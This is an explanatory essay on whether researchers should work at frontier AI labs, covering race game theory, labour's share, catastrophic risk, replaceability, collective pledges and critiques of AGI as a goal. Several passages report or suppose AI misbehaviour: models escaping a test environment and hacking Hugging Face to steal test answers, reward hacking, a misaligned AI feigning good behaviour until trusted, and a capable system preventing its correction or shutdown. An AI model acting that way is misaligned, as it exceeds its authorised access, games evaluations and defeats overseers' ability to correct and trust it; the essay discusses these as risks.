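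In a simplified version of the calculation, the states are equally strong, the winner takes all, a safe win is worth 1, and a state racing alone is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance and expects 0.5. A lone racer has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so it expects 0.85 minus 15% of the harm a catastrophe would do. Racing alone is therefore worse than a joint pause if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. But if the rival is already racing, a state that pauses is certain to lose and faces the same danger, so it does better by racing too. In this model, fear of catastrophe can sustain a joint pause, but it doesn't give a state a reason to pause while its rival is racing.

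In the full model, a state that pauses can still win. If both states fear catastrophe enough, they pause without needing to trust each other, but closely matched states that fear it less will race. In some cases the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A joint pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, so persuading governments that the winner will take everything makes agreement harder.

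### Agreeing to slow down

Even if an agreement would benefit everyone, the parties need a way to verify compliance and punish violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an agreement against major powers, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. American labs also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that even unfounded worries about antitrust action could deter labs from cooperating on safety, and proposes legal protection for those that do.

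More openness between rivals can make them more or less likely to stop. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes research on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. Learning this sooner makes it more attractive to stop first in the hope that the rival will follow. But a firm also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops.

Efforts to coordinate the pace of AI development now have considerable political support. Axios reported that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Alex Bores, a member of that assembly, has doubts about the companies' sincerity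 and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits.

### Owners against workers

Labour's share is the percentage of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest goes to owners as profits, dividends, rent and interest (Axios, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). In the United States, labour's share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), the lowest since the series began in 1947. A different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*, 2026). A year later it was 49.6% (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing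 Economy*, 2026).

AI cannot be responsible for most of the decline in labour's share of income, which began decades ago. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the recent fall largely predate the AI boom. He also saw no limit to how far the share could fall if the gains keep going to owners and a small number of firms.

Workers can receive a smaller share of national income and still earn more. Shares add up to 100%, so a contest over shares is zero-sum, but a contest over incomes need not be. Suppose national income is 100 and workers get 60. If AGI doubles national income and their share falls to 40%, workers get 80. They gain 20 and the owners gain 80.

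Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, expects roughly this in the long run. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Nobody then pays a worker more than the value of the computing power that could do the same job. The economy keeps growing as people build more computers, but wages stop growing with it, and labour's share approaches zero. Total wages still end up higher than before AGI. Restrepo argues that some workers could always form a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy workers as a group cannot earn less than they could there. Some workers still lose, especially if machines suddenly become able to do the last task that kept their skill scarce. Restrepo concedes that the argument weakens if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land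 or energy.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) similarly estimates that further automation would raise average wages while lowering labour's share of income and increasing inequality. The opposite result in *The Future of Work and Capital*, a collapse in wages, deserves less weight. In the textbook version of the paper's production function, adding machines never reduces what an extra hour of human work contributes, so a collapse would need some further assumption.

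Economists agree more about automation's effect on labour's share of income than about its effect on wages. In every standard model, sufficiently advanced automation drives labour's share towards zero, according to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). People might keep paying for things they want a human to provide, such as concerts, but the essay argues that this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent the decline, because concerts take time and machines may offer better ways to spend it.

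The claim that owners gain what workers lose is therefore probably wrong about total income, at least in the long run, but it is much stronger as a claim about power, because influence depends largely on relative wealth. People could live better than they do today and still have very little say in what happens to them if they own almost none of the economy.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this outcome depends partly on what developers choose to build. Among the AI tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance, one guides untrained people through every step, so the airline no longer needs skilled mechanics. Another suggests tests and handles paperwork for trained mechanics, who can then do more. Both might make maintenance cheaper, but only the second makes a mechanic's expertise more valuable. The AGI that OpenAI's charter describes is closer to the first tool.

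They also think that AI will more often be better at assisting experts than replacing them, because a tool that works alone has to be nearly flawless. This argument is becoming less reassuring as AI improves. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. If machines become reliable enough to work alone, they will continue to assist experts rather than replace them only where employers or governments choose that.

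### Staying ahead and staying out

Some people who dislike the race still think a careful developer should lead it. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, and Anthropic's "calculated bet" applies similar reasoning to companies. A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. A lab that is six months ahead can spend six extra months on safety before its rival catches up, but competing for that lead gives the rival a reason to hurry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, believes the company is trying its best but says it does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, Axios reported. If the work takes much longer than the lead lasts, a careful leader will have to choose, like any other developer, between proceeding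 without a solution and falling behind.

Another reply is that one person's refusal does not stop a race. The players in the two-lab example are labs, and a researcher who declines a job at most slows one of them slightly, depending on how easily it can hire someone else. If she would otherwise have joined the more careful lab, she may even help the less careful one. This is a serious problem for people who object only to the race, because by their own argument even a whole lab achieves little by stopping alone. They have more reason to press for rules that bind every lab, and they can do this from inside, as the more than 1,200 AI company employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier petition have done.

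The reply is weaker against people who refuse because they think taking part would be wrong, whether or not their refusal affects the outcome. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said in 2026 that he was leaving rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control. He could hold that view even if he expected the race to continue without him.

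## The objection that AGI could be catastrophic, and the case for joining anyway

People who fear that AGI could kill or permanently disempower humanity disagree about whether to work on it. Many on both sides think the danger is large, and they differ mostly over how one more researcher at a frontier lab would affect that danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone but stayed at the company.

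### Why AGI might be catastrophic

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line. Part of this training rewards answers that people or automated tests rate highly, and a system may learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says that researchers still have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Developers can retrain a chatbot that misbehaves, but a system more capable than they are might prevent them from correcting it, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.

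In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The models pursued a goal by means nobody had authorised, though this was far from a takeover.

A more capable system might give no such warning. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that a misaligned AI's best strategy could be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. An AI following that strategy would pass the same behavioural tests as a trustworthy one.

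Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied such risks for about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sees a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future. The best plan he knows of relies on luck or on AI systems working out how to make their successors safe, and he thinks it is nowhere near good enough. He still took a job at Anthropic, and he explained these views in the post announcing it, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Others with similar fears have left AGI companies, including Bilal Chughtai, who left Google DeepMind in 2026 warning that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

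### Refusing even safety work

Several software engineers asked Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier lab, and in *So you want to work at a frontier AI lab* (2025) Rogero says the answer is always no. Rogero argues that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable and that none of them is on track to solve alignment, so helping them brings extinction closer. Rogero also thinks a global halt to the development of superhuman AI is achievable.

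An engineer might answer that she would work only on safety. Rogero thinks she would be misjudging the labs' incentives, as does Remmelt Ellen (2024) in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*.

Safety work often makes AI more useful, and therefore more profitable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. The technique helps make models do what people want, but Rogero points out that it was also a breakthrough for selling chatbots. Developers who want a more capable model can use tests for dangerous abilities as targets, and research into how models work internally can suggest ways to make them more efficient. Ellen adds that a paper about a dangerous capability may inspire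 someone else to build it.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, concedes that human feedback arguably sped up the whole field. The organisation still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, though it says that which research does so is very controversial. The argument also applies well beyond the labs, because a university researcher who publishes a better alignment method gives it to every company. Entanglement is therefore a reason to be careful about what to study, wherever one works. It counts against lab jobs in particular because employees have less say over what happens to their results. Rogero warns that an employee may not be free to take an important safety insight elsewhere.

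Commercial pressure can also change a safety researcher's job after she accepts it. Ellen notes that DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do research with commercial uses, and that Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. A safety researcher whose manager moves her to product work can comply or lose her job. The pressure sometimes starts before hiring, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try for other roles instead.

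Rogero doubts that a researcher who joined could change the company from inside. She would first have to win an influential position without adopting the company's outlook, then push it to act against its financial interests and survive the backlash. Rogero also puts little faith in planning to raise the alarm later. Labs will probably restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may never be a single piece of evidence that would obviously alarm outsiders. These are good reasons for a new recruit not to expect much influence, but they are weaker for someone who already has seniority and access.

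Ellen's objection about credibility is harder to answer by doing good work. A respected safety team can help a lab recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers, and better research makes the team more reassuring. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic before he started there. Few employees do that, and most customers and politicians will never read such a post.

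Ellen makes the same complaint about 80,000 Hours, which advertises lab jobs to readers who want to do good. Ellen argues that if it stopped, a whole community would notice that something was wrong. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argues more narrowly that OpenAI has been too reckless and manipulative to deserve free help with hiring. 80,000 Hours kept some OpenAI roles but linked the listings to its guide on the risks. Its choices now matter more to people looking for AI jobs because it has stopped listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change, a change it explained in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026).

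80,000 Hours agrees with much of what the refusers say about how working at a lab affects a person's judgement. It warns that lab employees "are selected for their belief in the company's decisions", and that pay which rewards staying can become "golden handcuffs". Until May 2024 OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Employees typically receive equity, a stake in the company, in stages, which gives someone with growing doubts a reason to stay longer. Coxon left two months too early to keep any of theirs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

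As precautions, Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, and the company agreed that he would need its approval only for what he writes about his work there. But he would not promise to keep his opinions, since his new colleagues might turn out to be right. That is reasonable, but no precaution fully solves the problem that being persuaded by good arguments can feel much like being worn down by one's surroundings.

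### The case for joining

80,000 Hours recommends some roles at frontier labs that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk, including alignment research, policies for releasing models safely, and information security. It advises against the vast majority of other jobs there, from building more powerful models to sales and fundraising, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leadership. This sounds more cautious than an earlier reply to Ellen from Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the guide's first version. Hilton said that even a non-safety role at a lab could be the best career step for some readers.

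Information security shows why the type of role matters. A trained model consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting these weights is beneficial however responsible the company is. At a reckless company, this work also protects the company's lead, but a theft would give the model to someone who may be even more reckless.

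For alignment researchers, the main attraction of the labs is access to stronger models than the public can use, more computing power, and better tools for experiments. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, one of the two models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so outsiders could not have studied it beforehand. If the most dangerous behaviour appears first in unreleased systems, somebody who understands alignment needs to work at the labs that build them.

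Some people who join also hope to influence decisions at other companies. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its safety precautions to how capable its models became, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. Karnofsky wants more of this, and thinks a competitive lab can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, make responsibility an advantage in recruiting, and tell the public what its models can do.

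Karnofsky compares this to campaigns that asked food companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. Many firms agreed because the change was cheap, and he estimates that companies have kept about half of these pledges, perhaps more. That is a large improvement for hens, but a safety measure that only half the labs adopt might be worth much less if one careless lab can cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky replies that partial adoption still helps, because the careful companies' AI systems could detect and counter a rogue system.

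All of these benefits depend on the lab staying near the front, which means continuing to build more powerful AI. 80,000 Hours describes this as a difficult tightrope to walk. A researcher who joins to gain influence therefore needs some reason to think her influence will do at least as much good as her employer's progress does harm.

People who join despite the risk usually argue that AGI is coming anyway. Karnofsky thinks too many of the labs either don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them, so he rejects the idea that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all slow down if they could trust each other. Even if everyone who shared his fears avoided AI companies, he expects only "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He would like AI to move more slowly, but thinks losing careful people would do more harm than the slowdown would do good.

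Carlsmith thinks that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to develop superintelligence with today's knowledge, and that the only viable justification for trying is that someone else would do it instead. A commenter replied that his post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". A researcher can oppose a project and still join it because they think it will go less badly with their help, but that decision depends heavily on a forecast of what other people will do.

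Karnofsky offered no data for his forecast of a "slight slowing down", and later events make it look too low. In July 2026, lab employees seeking ways to slow AI development signed the Pacing the Frontier petition. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. If people like these all left the industry, the slowdown would probably be more than slight. However, many of the signatories may be much less worried than Karnofsky, and signing a petition does not mean they would be willing to leave.

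Some people who say AGI is inevitable have other reasons for building it. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that their motives include optimism about AI's benefits and a desire to avoid ending up in a "permanent underclass". Carlsmith warns that people can use inevitability as an excuse when they mainly want to be part of the action.

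The best-known advocates of joining are also not independent of one another. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which employed Carlsmith. It is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, whose podcast Wiblin hosts. They are open about these ties, and their arguments may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

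### What one refusal changes

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one person refused the job. Suppose a recruit would add 1.0 unit of progress a year to a lab's models, and the next-best candidate would add 0.9. If she refuses, the effect on progress depends on how quickly the lab fills the post.

| What happens | Progress in the first year | Lost through her refusal |
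|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 1.0 | 0 |
| She refuses and the next-best candidate starts at once | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| She refuses and the next-best candidate starts after six months | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| She refuses and the post stays empty all year | 0 | 1.0 |

A six-month vacancy makes the loss more than five times as large. Even when the lab fills the post at once, the loss to the industry can exceed 0.1. Suppose the lab hires its next-best candidate from a rival, which replaces him with a university researcher who adds 0.7. If the first recruit had accepted, the two labs would have gained 1.0 and 0.9, for a total of 1.9. Because the recruit declined, they gain 0.9 and 0.7, for a total of 1.6, so the industry loses 0.3 even though the first lab loses only 0.1.

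Replaceability also reduces the good that someone can do by joining. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that if safety-minded people stay away, the labs will hire others who care less about safety. Suppose the recruit would produce 0.5 units of useful safety work, and her replacement only 0.2. By accepting, she adds 0.1 units of capability and 0.3 units of safety. If she discounts the harm because somebody else would have done most of it, she should discount her safety work in the same way and not take credit for all 0.5 units. It is unclear whether the trade is worthwhile, because nobody knows how much safety work offsets a given advance in capabilities. Rogero tells people who expect to add little to capabilities that humanity's future should not depend on their being mediocre at their jobs.

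80,000 Hours also thinks that replaceability is a poor excuse for harmful work. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do better than the next person on the list, and the high pay and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent. The organisation adds that there is a strong common-sense case against doing work you believe is harmful, even if it would happen anyway. One of its anonymous advisers disagreed, arguing that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more person would increase their number by only 1/6,000. That calculation treats all researchers as equally productive, which someone with an offer from a frontier lab has reason to doubt.

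Sun infers from salaries that AI talent is "incredibly scarce". But high salaries don't show how long a post would stay empty. If a slightly better model wins most of the customers, a lab may pay a fortune for the best candidate even when dozens of others would contribute 90% as much. Google DeepMind's experience is more suggestive. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August 2026 several of the lab's top researchers had left for competitors and its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late, which some company sources attributed partly to low morale. But low morale is not a staff shortage, and researchers who move to a rival continue to advance AI there.

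Better evidence would show how long research posts stay open and how well second-choice hires perform. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examines public job advertisements for signs of the labs' plans and bottlenecks, and someone could track the same pages to see how quickly jobs disappear. But labs may recruit their best people without advertising, so it would be more useful to have their own records of how long it took to find someone else after a candidate declined, and whether that person's projects went noticeably worse.

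If a lab has more good ideas than chips to test them on, a new researcher would take some computing time from her colleagues, so the lab loses less than the work she would have done if she declines to join.

Evidence of a severe shortage of candidates would strengthen the case against working on capabilities, because refusing would slow the lab. It would also strengthen the case for taking a safety role that the lab could not otherwise fill. 80,000 Hours says that some safety roles are very hard to hire for. If there were plenty of near-equal candidates, neither choice would change much, and the decision would depend more on whether taking part is wrong in itself. The answer may also change as AI takes over more of the research. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells lab employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon".

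### Refusing together

A lab that loses one researcher can hire the next-best candidate, but it could hardly replace several hundred at once. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, describes a conditional pledge intended to let researchers act together. Each signatory would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed, with both numbers still to be set. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

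Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. Nobody has to stop work until enough others have committed to do the same, so a researcher can sign without risking a pointless sacrifice. The pledge also addresses Karnofsky's worry that careful people would withdraw and leave the field to everyone else, because employees of the careful labs keep working if employees of the less careful labs do not sign.

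The same feature makes the pledge hard to trigger. The proposal provisionally counts seven frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. If N were 100, and six labs had 300 signatories each while the seventh had 99, nobody would stop. Leaving out the labs where signatures are hardest to get would make the threshold easier to reach but the stoppage less useful. One commenter estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long stoppage that excluded those labs would let them overtake it.

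The organisers would first survey lab employees to find out what version of the pledge they might accept. They would then build a website that verified each signatory's employer, published a running total for each lab under a code name, and kept individual names secret until the pledge took effect. The pledge's proposer knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. The survey would probably also need approval from an ethics board, so the organisers would need a partner such as a university.

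The obvious danger for the signatories is losing their jobs. Many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, and someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China could also face government scrutiny. The proposal takes some inspiration from biologists who voluntarily stopped trying to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Those biologists gave up a promising line of research, but they did not have to halt the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies.

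No survey or pledge website appears to have followed. The proposer could not lead the project and invited others to take it up. The nearest thing to collective action since then has been Pacing the Frontier, which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI. It does not ask companies to slow down now or employees to stop work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

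On the day the statement appeared, 267 of its 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. They withheld their names even though their own executives had signed the request. A pledge to stop work would be a much bigger commitment, although it would keep their names secret until enough others had joined.

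People who sign a pledge may also fail to keep it. In 2018 DeepMind and some of Google's leading researchers pledged not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a later government contract, and in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) he complained that the signatories had stayed when Google signed the contract. Turner later added that one of them, Jeff Dean, had since left and so honoured the pledge. According to Axios, however, Dean said he left because he would have more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries outside a public company.

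The survey would be worth doing even if it didn't lead to a pledge. Karnofsky and Rogero disagree about how much difference worried researchers could make by staying away, and neither knows how many at each lab would be willing to stop. A low count would need careful interpretation, because visas and mortgages could make even worried researchers unwilling to stop.

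## The objection that AGI is the wrong scientific goal

Some researchers avoid frontier labs even though they don't expect AGI to hurt anyone. They think AGI is too confused an idea to guide research, or that the labs' methods will never produce it. Recent progress is strong evidence about the methods, but much weaker evidence about whether the goal makes sense.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* makes the most detailed case against AGI as a scientific goal. Sixteen researchers, including Margaret Mitchell and Eryk Salvaggio, published it in 2025 at a leading machine-learning conference. It describes six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes all six worse. It does not say that anyone should turn down a job, and two of the sixteen worked at Google.

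### The six traps

The first trap, which the paper calls the illusion of consensus, is that people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. One engineer working towards AGI may mean a machine that outperforms people at most paid work, as in OpenAI's charter. Another may mean a system that learns new skills efficiently, which is how the AI researcher François Chollet defines it, and such a system might not be able to do any job when first switched on. According to the paper, the problem is that the shared word hides this disagreement. Disagreement itself can be useful. People also disagree about what privacy means, and this has helped them adapt the idea to new technology.

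The paper uses the phrase "supercharging bad science" to describe what happens when researchers test vague ideas. In one of its examples, researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without first showing that this ability is related to what people call imagination. The paper also criticizes researchers for often trying things until something works, then writing up the result as if they had set out to test a hypothesis. It is hard to think of a result that would refute the hypothesis that a system is a step towards AGI.

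Another trap is presuming value-neutrality, or treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on what people value. The paper compares intelligence to health, since calling someone healthy both describes them and expresses approval. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined "universal intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up how well the agent does in every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. This seemingly neutral formula depends on a judgment that achieving goals matters more than choosing good ones.

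In a goal lottery, researchers adopt goals because of luck or incentives. Researchers neglected deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, for decades while companies invested in expert systems, which follow rules written by specialists. Deep learning took off in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations at once had become widely available. The paper suggests that AGI now benefits from similar accidents and incentives. This is a good argument for funding several approaches at once, since deep learning's supporters were right when most of the field thought they were wrong. But it does not show that AGI is a bad goal.

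The paper describes "generality debt", in which developers rely on a system's generality to put off hard decisions about what it is for. This is similar to "technical debt", which programmers take on when they use a shortcut that someone will have to fix later. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including doing many tasks, being trainable for any task and coping with unfamiliar data. A company that promises hospitals a "general" medical assistant could delay deciding whether it must handle rare diseases or work in Swahili until a doctor needs it to.

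The last trap is normalized exclusion, in which a narrow group chooses the goals of research. The paper argues that this harms the communities left out and also makes the research worse. Developers claim that AI can replace experts in some field, and journalists repeat the claim without asking those experts. Psychologists have studied intelligence for generations and still disagree about what it is, but AI researchers often ignore their debates. The cost of computing narrows the group further, because even leading universities have a small fraction of the companies' computing power.

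Most of these problems would remain if everyone stopped saying "AGI". Researchers would still chase high scores on popular tests, because high scores bring money and prestige. The paper claims only that the goal of AGI makes the problems worse, and it supports this with examples rather than a comparison between research aimed at AGI and other AI research. The examples make the claim plausible but don't show how large the effect is.

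### Many goals instead of one

The paper makes three recommendations. Researchers should describe their goals specifically enough for others to judge whether the goals are worthwhile and whether a system meets them. The field should pursue many goals in many ways, for instance by sharing computing power more evenly among different approaches. And more people should help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields and the workers who label data.

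A lab could follow some of this advice without giving up AGI. While pursuing general AI, Google DeepMind also built AlphaFold for the specific scientific goal of predicting the shapes of proteins. A researcher who wants to work on such problems might do well at a frontier lab, as long as the company keeps funding that work.

The obvious reply to the paper is that AGI needs a better definition. Its authors take this seriously. They discuss a proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind to grade AI systems by how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by level. They concede that this avoids some of the traps, but give three reasons for abandoning the goal anyway:

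- People usually want AGI as a single goal for the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many.
- The word now attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.
- If the field does need a common goal, it should be to support and benefit people.

The third reason is the weakest, because benefiting people is a much vaguer goal than OpenAI's, and the frontier labs already claim to pursue it. The first is stronger, because AGI would still be a single goal however it was defined.

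Vagueness alone is fairly easy to fix. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a test that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers to the term AGI. An AI system passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI and it does the work. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve. This threshold would be laborious to measure but is reasonably clear. It should satisfy researchers who object only to vagueness, and it gives those who think replacing half of paid work is a bad aim something more definite to object to.

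The companies have also become less attached to the term AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The two companies replaced this clause with a fixed date in 2032, according to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, which also quotes Sam Altman calling AGI "not a super-useful term". But Altman has not given up the goal, and was still promising everyone "a personal AGI" in June 2026.

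### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, let alone aim at. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can and should keep control of it as a tool.

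They divide progress into several stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, such as code editors. People and organisations adopt the products, and eventually change how they work to make better use of them. Different things limit how fast each stage can go, so a sudden improvement in methods doesn't necessarily cause a sudden change in the economy. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic program still has to train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

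In *AGI is not a milestone*, a follow-up of May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could not miss an explosion, and the bomb's effects were immediate. They argue that nobody will be able to identify the moment when AGI arrives, because each way of defining it fails:

| What the definition is based on | Example | Narayanan and Kapoor's objection |
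|---|---|---|
| Effects on the world | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Nobody can test this in a lab, because it depends on what society lets AI do |
| Inner workings | Understanding causes as people do | These are hard to observe, and a system can pass tests without them |
| Behaviour in tests | High marks in exams | Developers can improve the marks without making the system useful |

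Medical research illustrates the first objection. However capable an AI system is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job unless people allow it to run experiments on patients.

They also distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning what people allow it to affect. They think companies will have good business reasons to supervise capable systems, and that regulators can require more supervision. The Hugging Face break-in makes this less reassuring, because OpenAI's models used their capability to gain power that nobody had given them.

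Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in May 2025 that they could be wrong about AI improving itself without limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argued that their framework would still apply, because the benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. The break-in also fits this claim poorly, since one of the models was an unreleased prototype.

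Critics also dispute the speed limits. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which takes time. Ajeya Cotra, who has written influential forecasts of AI progress, asks whether systems could instead learn in areas where data is plentiful and apply those skills elsewhere. If they can, a better model could shorten the later stages as well as the first. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI may be very different from a normal technology, and suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that explains the view's popularity, it isn't evidence about how quickly organisations will adopt AI.

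Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor has no strong moral reason to refuse a job at a frontier lab, but may find the work less important than the lab does. She might achieve more in a hospital or a regulator's office, where people decide how to use what the labs have already built.

### What LeCun rejected

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta after 12 years to start a company, now called AMI Labs (for "advanced machine intelligence"). He rejects both the term AGI and the industry's main route to it, but he still wants much the same result.

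LeCun announced that the company would continue a research programme he had pursued at Meta and New York University, according to Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*. It would build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan complex sequences of actions. He said independence would "maximise" the programme's "broad impact", as Capital Brief's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to depart* reported.

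LeCun said more bluntly in a later interview that doing the same thing as other companies that build large language models was "not my interest". He also said he had told Mark Zuckerberg that he could do his own work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta" (both quoted in Abdullahi, *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*). WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* quotes him calling the idea of extending language models until they reach human-level intelligence "complete nonsense".

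LeCun wants to build "world models" instead. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, while a world model would predict how its surroundings will change, such as a glass falling when it is pushed off a table. A robot with a good world model could predict the results of several actions and choose the best one before moving. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's argument that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot has from all the text online. Children born blind take in far less visual data and still learn to reason, which makes the comparison less persuasive.

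Yann LeCun objects to the concept of AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. The paper argues that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they overlook what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other humans, since ordinary programs beat him easily. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answered that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

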